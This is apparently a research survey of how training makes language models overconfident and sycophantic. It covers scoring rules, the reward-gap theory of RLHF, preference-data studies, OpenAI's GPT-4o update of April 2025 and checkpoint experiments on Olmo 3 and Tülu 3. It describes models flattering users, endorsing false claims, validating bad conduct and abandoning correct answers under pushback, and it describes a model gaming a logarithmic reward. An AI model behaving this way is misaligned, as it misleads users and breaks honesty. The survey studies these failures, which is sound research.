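The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36. A model that states the true probability $p$ that its answers are right gets an average reward of $p^2$, so becoming more accurate also raises its reward.

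Some proper scoring rules work less well than the Brier score. In a small artificial task, Damani and colleagues tried a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes without limit. The model learned to choose an option that didn't exist and state a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. When accuracy and the logarithmic score have equal weight, honest answers earn more than this strategy only if they are right more than about 65% of the time. Under the Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

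Ma and colleagues tested the Brier method on mathematics. It lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.139, compared with 0.372 under ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy averaged 56.5%, less than one point below the 57.4% of a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence, although the gap was 7 points on the 2024 AIME competition. Ma and colleagues stress the larger drop from 60.4%, the average for a GRPO model that didn't have to state its confidence.

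The paper that introduces DCPO attributes the poorer calibration to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Answers with higher confidence are more often right, so an update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence. When the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering confidence. DCPO gives the reasoning and the stated confidence percentage separate rewards and applies each reward only to its own tokens.

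DCPO rewards the model's stated confidence for being close to a mix of whether the answer was right and the share of right answers in its group. The group's share is needed because the penalty is the absolute difference, which isn't a proper scoring rule for a single right-or-wrong outcome. If the penalty used only that outcome, it would favor a claim of 100% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

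The choice of training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward is proper. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes, such as the result of an experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while models trained on the same reward with PPO or with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, were well calibrated.

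Bereket and Leskovec trace the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 75% while the other half say 85%. The higher forecast earns 0.125 more than the lower one if the event happens and 0.511 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences almost cancel out, so the forecasts stay near 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences 2. The higher forecast then scores 2 more in 80% of cases and 2 less in the other 20%, an average advantage of 1.2. GRPO therefore keeps pushing the forecast toward 100%, and removing the division would stop this without changing the reward.

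## Why can training on preferences produce sycophancy?

A reward that favors agreement can make a model sycophantic, much as one that favors confident answers can make it overconfident. Whether people's preferences favor agreement depends partly on what counts as sycophancy.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that vitamin C cures flu, attaches an essay on the subject and mentions shouting at a colleague who disagreed. A model could agree with the false claim, praise the essay even if it is weak, or tell the user that the shouting was justified. Researchers call all three sycophancy, but only the vitamin C claim can be checked against medical evidence.

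Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with a checkable error, and only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. They also asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviors are. The average ratings were very reliable (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but individual researchers often disagreed (0.18). The researchers rated switching from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure as the most sycophantic behavior and were nearly neutral about deferential language. About 89% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy, although the evidence is less settled than their agreement would suggest.

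Changing the definition of sycophancy can reverse a ranking of models. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what it calls social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, by testing 11 models on requests for personal advice. On general advice questions, the models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people.

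To measure how often models endorse people's conduct, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite each story from the other side. On average, the tested models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Gemini and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

Even within ELEPHANT, the models' ranking depends on the test. When Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, Gemini validated posters about as often as people did. When responding to general requests for advice, it did so 52 percentage points more often than people did, slightly above the average for all the models.

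High validation scores may partly reflect ordinary politeness. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the score counts any acknowledgment of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that AI judges sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the user.

### What people and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that preference data reward agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features in a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest,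 since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The data also rewarded truthfulness.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That comparison heavily favored the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts as judged by another reward model, while the plain corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

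Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it gave kinder feedback on arguments the user liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. The reward model evidently gave higher scores to agreement in some situations and to accuracy in others.

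Cheng and colleagues looked for social sycophancy in preference data by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. They used 1,445 advice questions from three datasets and 10,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Share of answers that | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoid direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
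| Accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small. There was no significant difference in how often answers accepted the user's framing, so these data don't explain why models so rarely challenge a user's assumptions.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI judge rate both the user's claims and how far each answer agreed with them. In HH-RLHF, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.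 They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

Their more detailed figures for Chatbot Arena don't fit that conclusion well. The gap there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For those invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore encourage a model to endorse bad conduct, while training on Community Alignment could slightly discourage it.

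### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a weak preference can produce a large change in the tilted optimum, the best possible model under a reward and a KL penalty. Here $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, as in the earlier formulas. Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of that weight, so a weight of 0.1 is $\beta = 10$ in their notation.

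Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse it. Under the tilted optimum, the agreement rate $p^*$ is the average of $A(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, divided by $Z$, the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ alone. Subtracting $p$ gives

$$p^* - p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A(y),\; e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)$$

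Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Call the two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. In terms of odds, the result is

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one and the penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. The odds become 1.85, and the agreement rate rises to about 65%. If correcting answers score 0.2 higher instead, the rate falls to about 3%. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, the same 0.2 advantage for agreement raises the rate only to 23%.

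When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition becomes simpler:

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the mean rewards of the two kinds of answer. The direction of change now depends only on which mean is higher. The approximation works well in the example at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 52% instead of 65%.

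With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can affect the agreement rate more than the mean scores do. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher mean score, 1 compared with 0.3. If the agreement rate starts at 20%, it rises to 23% at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 4%, the opposite of what the mean gap alone would predict, because the optimum concentrates on the few corrections that score 3.

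The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when a model almost never agrees with a false belief, so training raises its rate of agreement only slightly. With the original gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, a rate of 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%. Two models trained on the same reward could therefore end up with very different rates because one started out more confident about the facts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) raises the related measurement problem that the share of answers a model changes reflects both how much the user's claim shifts it and how confident it was in its first answer.

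Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The change in the agreement rate is then

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A(y),\; U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so a small gap in scores has the same effect as a large one. If the model agrees with the user 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every answer that corrects the user, the highest-scoring of four answers is sycophantic 59% of the time and the highest-scoring of 16 is sycophantic 97% of the time.

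### How labellers' bias enters the reward

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the standard reward model can fit the labellers' preferences exactly, Shapira and colleagues show that the mean gap equals the average log-odds of those choices:

$$\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

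The gap of 0.2 in the example means that labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, that slight bias raises the agreement rate from 20% to 65%.

However, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward than corrective ones. Suppose that, for every ten agreeing answers, labellers prefer nine to a correction 60% of the time each, but prefer the tenth, an outrageous one, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the mean reward slightly favors correction. If the reward model can't fit the preferences exactly, the link between bias and reward holds only when the bias exceeds a threshold that depends on the fitting error.

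Labellers might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, using separate labellers would help, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test this.

### How often does the reward favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues used three public reward models of up to 7 billion parameters to measure the gap in reward between answers that support the user and answers that stick to the facts. They took prompts from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, in which the user suggests an answer or asks "Are you sure?", and instructed a model to write 64 answers of each kind per prompt. The supportive answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

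That share is uncertain because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Their prompts also include a wording in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks for the model's favorite color. Agreeing with the user isn't a factual error in either case, so the share could be different when the user's belief is false.

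Even so, a reward that favors correction on most prompts can still make a model more sycophantic overall. Suppose the gap is +0.2 on 35% of prompts and −0.2 on the rest, with $\beta = 0.1$. A model that starts with a 20% rate of sycophancy on every prompt rises to 65% on the first group and falls to 3% on the second, for an average of 25%. The increase outweighs the decrease because a rate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. If the model started at 50%, its average would drop to 39%.

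To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a Llama 3 SFT model. Sycophancy rose with $N$ where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. This is a fairly weak test, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it shows that gaps measured on answers written to instructions carry over to answers that another model writes without those instructions. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

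Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly by training models with different rewards. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading guide that emphasized it and another that favored its opposite. The guide that emphasized social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

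They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the judge's scores as the reward. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of tests when the guide emphasized the value, 36.9% when it favored the opposite, and 37.9% when it was neutral. The difference between the paired guides had the same sign for all 20 values, but it was small even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the sign varied. Every run used GRPO, so the content of the reward determined whether sycophancy rose.

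Preference data may also increase sycophancy without visibly favoring agreement. In the DPO data that Blank and colleagues studied, 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones expressed agreement, and a text search found only 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact. Training on these pairs still passed on sycophantic agreement to the model. Counting agreeable answers in a dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict how sycophantic the trained model will be. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT, before any preference training. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't rule this out, because it explains how preference training changes a model's initial rate of sycophancy but not where that rate came from.

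### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the agreement rate is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which cancels the gap and leaves the agreement rate at 20%. The penalty is zero where the reward already favors correction. The resulting optimum is the closest model, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all models no more sycophantic than the reference, so it keeps as much as possible of the reward's effect on other behavior.

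The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already had. Calculating it separately for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the practical version uses a single value for all false-belief prompts and limits only the average rate of sycophancy across them. The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. That may be feasible for a claim about vitamin C, but there is often no agreed right answer for judging praise of an essay or approval of someone's conduct. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

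### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved a change to the reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

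OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can change which answers a combined reward favors. Suppose answers that agree with the user score 0.2 lower than answers that correct the user on the main signal, but 0.4 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, agreeing answers score 0.08 lower overall, and training reduces agreement. If the main signal has 60%, they score 0.04 higher, and training increases it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

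OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

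OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

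The episode fits the theory of reward gaps, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new signal. The same update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some of the sycophancy users noticed in April 2025 could therefore have come from the changes to memory rather than the reward.

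## Which training stages raise sycophancy?

The theory of reward gaps predicts how preference training changes a model's rate of agreement with the user, but finding where that rate rises requires testing checkpoints from every stage. Researchers who have tested such checkpoints disagree about whether sycophancy comes from pretraining, SFT or preference training. Much of the disagreement arises because their tests differ in how the user pressures the model.

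### The early disagreement

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short user biography that included an opinion, then asked a question with two options, one of which matched that opinion. A model with no tendency to agree would choose the matching option about half the time. The share of matching answers rose steeply with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, but depended little on the number of RLHF steps. Large base models agreed with the user even before any RLHF.

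Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, raised agreement in every model, by an average of 26% in the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuned models couldn't distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

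They also used SFT to reduce sycophancy. In the new training examples, a user agreed or disagreed with a claim, and the right answer depended only on whether the claim was true. Training for another thousand steps on a mix of these examples and the original instruction data lowered agreement with users' opinions by 4.7% to 10.0%. The larger models also stopped endorsing obviously false sums when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model began to endorse all of them. SFT raised sycophancy with one dataset and, in most tests, lowered it with another.

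The finding about base models did not hold for OpenAI's. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Anthropic's question sets on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 gave the answer matching the user's view an average probability of about 54%, close to an even split. Results were very similar when measured by how often that answer was the more probable one, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic's models.

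In an earlier run, the name of the training method was a poor guide to how sycophantic three OpenAI models were. Text-davinci-001 agreed with the user 60% of the time and text-davinci-002 95%, although OpenAI had trained both with a variant of SFT. Text-davinci-003, trained with PPO, agreed 93% of the time, within 2 percentage points of text-davinci-002. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

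### Claims in the prompt and objections afterwards

Some of these results conflict because the studies measured different behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines in two ways. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

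Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Post-trained models dropped theirs more often at every level of confidence. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had low confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in.

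A model's confidence can hide the effect of a claim in the prompt. Let the model's lead be the log-odds of its own answer over the wrong answer that the user names:

$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{named answer})}$$

The user's claim reduces this lead, and the model switches to the named answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. A claim that reduces the lead by 2 units will change the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not of one with a lead of 4. Post-training made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times as large. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim reduces its lead by just as much.

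The paper attributes much of the early disagreement to differences in what the studies tested. Perez's and Wei's teams tested opinions stated in the prompt, which already affected base models, while later studies tested objections. But this can't explain why OpenAI's base models differed from Anthropic's, because both took the same test. Differences in pretraining data are a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this on those models.

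### Dropping a correct answer in Olmo 3

Blank and colleagues measured how often models drop a correct answer after an objection. They tested 49 checkpoints on 14,042 MMLU questions and used 1,000 of the 1,032 that every checkpoint answered correctly. The 11 objections in their main test don't name a different answer. A supplementary test used six that do, such as "But isn't the answer B?"

| Model | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
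|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| SFT checkpoint, then SFT on the preferred answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO on Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same with the labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After RLVR | 5.3% | 65.7% |
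| SFT checkpoint, then DPO on new Qwen3 pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

In the main test, DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's sycophancy rate, and RLVR left it almost unchanged. The rate depended heavily on the objection's wording. One of the 11 objections changed 65% of the SFT model's answers, and another changed none. DPO raised the rate for ten of the wordings and left it at zero for the other, so the increase doesn't depend on a single phrase.

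The increase disappears when the user names a wrong answer, because the SFT model already gave in almost every time. Blank and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their conclusions, since models ranked in mostly the same order on both tests. But the order of Olmo 3's training stages changed. For Tülu 3, DPO on new Qwen3 pairs made the model give in more often in the main test and less often when the user named an answer. Their conclusion about DPO therefore applies when the user objects without suggesting another answer, not to sycophantic agreement in general.

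### Same answers, different objectives

Blank and colleagues compared objectives on the same preference data. SFT on the preferred answers raised sycophancy 46% as much as DPO did. Six other contrastive objectives, which learn from both good and bad answers, gave sycophancy rates of 32% to 45%, compared with 32% for DPO.

The figures for IPO and the APO-Down variant are less reliable than the others, because the APO-Down model failed to give a readable choice in 49% of its second answers and the IPO model failed in 27%. ORPO and SimPO scored 44% and 39% with far fewer unreadable answers, so the general result doesn't depend on those two models. SFT's learning rate was five times as high as DPO's, so it's unlikely that SFT had less effect simply because its updates were too small.

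SFT and DPO can respond differently to the same preferred answers because DPO also learns from the rejected ones. Suppose one teacher, $C$, writes every preferred answer and another, $R$, writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of $p_C(y)/p_R(y)$, the ratio of the probabilities that the two teachers give to answer $y$. The best possible DPO model is then

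$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The same preferred answers can lower sycophancy under SFT and raise it under DPO. For example, suppose a reference model gives in to objections 20% of the time, a preferred teacher 10% and a rejected teacher 1%. SFT on the preferred teacher's replies would pull the model's rate down toward 10%. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would multiply its odds of giving in by 11, raising the rate to 73%.

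Real preference data are less direct because they contain almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact. The formula applies only if the model learns a general difference between the teachers from ordinary answers and carries it over to its responses when a user objects.

### What the teachers pass on

In about half of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In nearly all the rest, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 38%, compared with 21% for the judged pairs alone. Qwen3 32B itself gave in to 13.6% of objections, and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%.

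Blank and colleagues trained 15 more DPO models, using different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families on the same prompts. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.76). The preferred teacher's rate alone mattered less. Llama 3.1 8B gave in 45% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 26%, but a student trained to prefer the 8B model's answers gave in only 14% of the time.

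Reversing the labels on the Qwen3 pairs lowered the student's rate to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the SFT checkpoint. Only the choice of preferred answer changed, while the prompts, answers and objective stayed the same. This is strong causal evidence that the data determined the direction of the effect. The reversed model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so it had not become resistant to all pressure.

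Sycophancy may not be the trait that the teachers pass on. Counting the original pair, the paper lists 16 pairings, and the teachers' relative sycophancy correctly predicts whether the student rises above or falls below the SFT checkpoint in 14 of them. So does their relative size. Two comparisons separate the explanations:

- Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, at 5.3% and 6.7%. Yet preferring the larger model raised the student's rate to 24.5%, and preferring the smaller one lowered it to 6.6%, as size would predict.
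- OLMo 2 32B gave in less often than OLMo 2 7B, at 27% and 46%. Preferring the smaller model raised the student's rate to 17.9%, and preferring the larger one left it at 11.9%, as sycophancy would predict.

The difference between the two Qwen3 teachers is small, so the result for the OLMo 2 pair is probably more informative. Still, a student might learn some broader trait of larger models, such as giving more weight to the user's last message.

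DPO does not always raise sycophancy. Tülu 3's original DPO data, built by having a GPT model judge a large pool of answers, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27%. They recommend taking preferred and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge choose them from a large pool. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only factual multiple-choice questions, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of sycophancy.

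### Why filtering individual examples fails

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the training examples that teach sycophancy. They measured how activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, changed on average between the SFT and DPO models on the test conversations. They then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing 60,000 of these pairs had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behavior.

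Choosing preference pairs to make a model more sycophantic didn't work much better than choosing them at random. Blank and colleagues scored each Qwen3 pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. After training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, the sycophancy rate was less than 3 percentage points higher than after training on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, there was no difference.

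The results for random subsets help explain both failures. Training on 10,000 random Qwen3 pairs gave a rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27%, 75,000 gave 31% and 100,000 gave 33%. If a filter removed 60,000 of the 125,000 Qwen3 pairs, the remaining 65,000 would still be enough for a rate near 30%. The rise from 12.5% to 38.1%, spread evenly over all 125,000 pairs, is a shift of only about 0.00001 in log-odds per pair, so the pairs can produce it together even if no single pair looks sycophantic.

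When exactly one of the two answers in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. The simplest version of the reward-gap theory, in which the data visibly reward agreement, is therefore an unlikely explanation for Olmo 3.

### RLHF with a learned reward

None of the objectives in this experiment uses a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to RLHF. The evidence on RLHF is mixed. Perez's team found little change in sycophancy over RLHF steps, Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and Shapira's team found a PPO model more sycophantic than its SFT version. None of the three compared RLHF with DPO on the same preference pairs. A reward model might miss the faint differences that DPO learns from, or it might learn and amplify them.

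### Other tests of the same stages

*Don't Blame The Preferences* argues that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, based on three tests of each training stage of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The pushback test counts the correct answers a model drops after increasingly strong rebuttals. The opinion test uses Perez's questions, and the social test uses several measures from ELEPHANT, including validation and indirect advice.

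| Test and model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Pushback, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
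| Social, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Between the base and SFT checkpoints, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points in all three models, while the pushback score fell. But in SmolLM3, the fall came from an extra training stage between the two checkpoints, which lowered the pushback score to 24.5% before SFT raised it to 53.4%. The paper emphasizes that SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. For opinions, that ratio is misleading because a neutral model would score 50%, not zero. If only the points above 50% are counted, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83% of what it had after preference training. The largest increase after SFT,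 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came during RLVR.

Blank and colleagues found that DPO had a much larger effect on Olmo 3, probably in part because their main test used bare objections. The rebuttals in the other pushback test could include reasons, citations or a different answer, and the SFT model already gave in to most of them.

The paper also scored training data by how strongly it activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside each model. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The paper infers that SFT provides more exposure to sycophancy. This reasoning fits SFT better than DPO, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers and can have a large effect even with a small dataset. Many SFT examples also came from models that had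 already been through preference training, which could have introduced the sycophancy in those examples.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, for instance that an action in a moral story was wrong, and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark serves as a control, since models may change their answers even when the user doesn't disagree. One early Olmo 3 checkpoint abandoned 46% of the prewritten answers after a neutral remark. Subtracting the rate of change after neutral remarks from the rate after disagreement gives the effect of the disagreement itself.

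In most model lines, models gave in to disagreement before any post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra rate at which the model abandoned its answers jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when instruction data entered the last part of pretraining. In Apertus, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. A recent "base model" may therefore have already been trained on instruction data, which may explain some of the conflict with studies of older base models.

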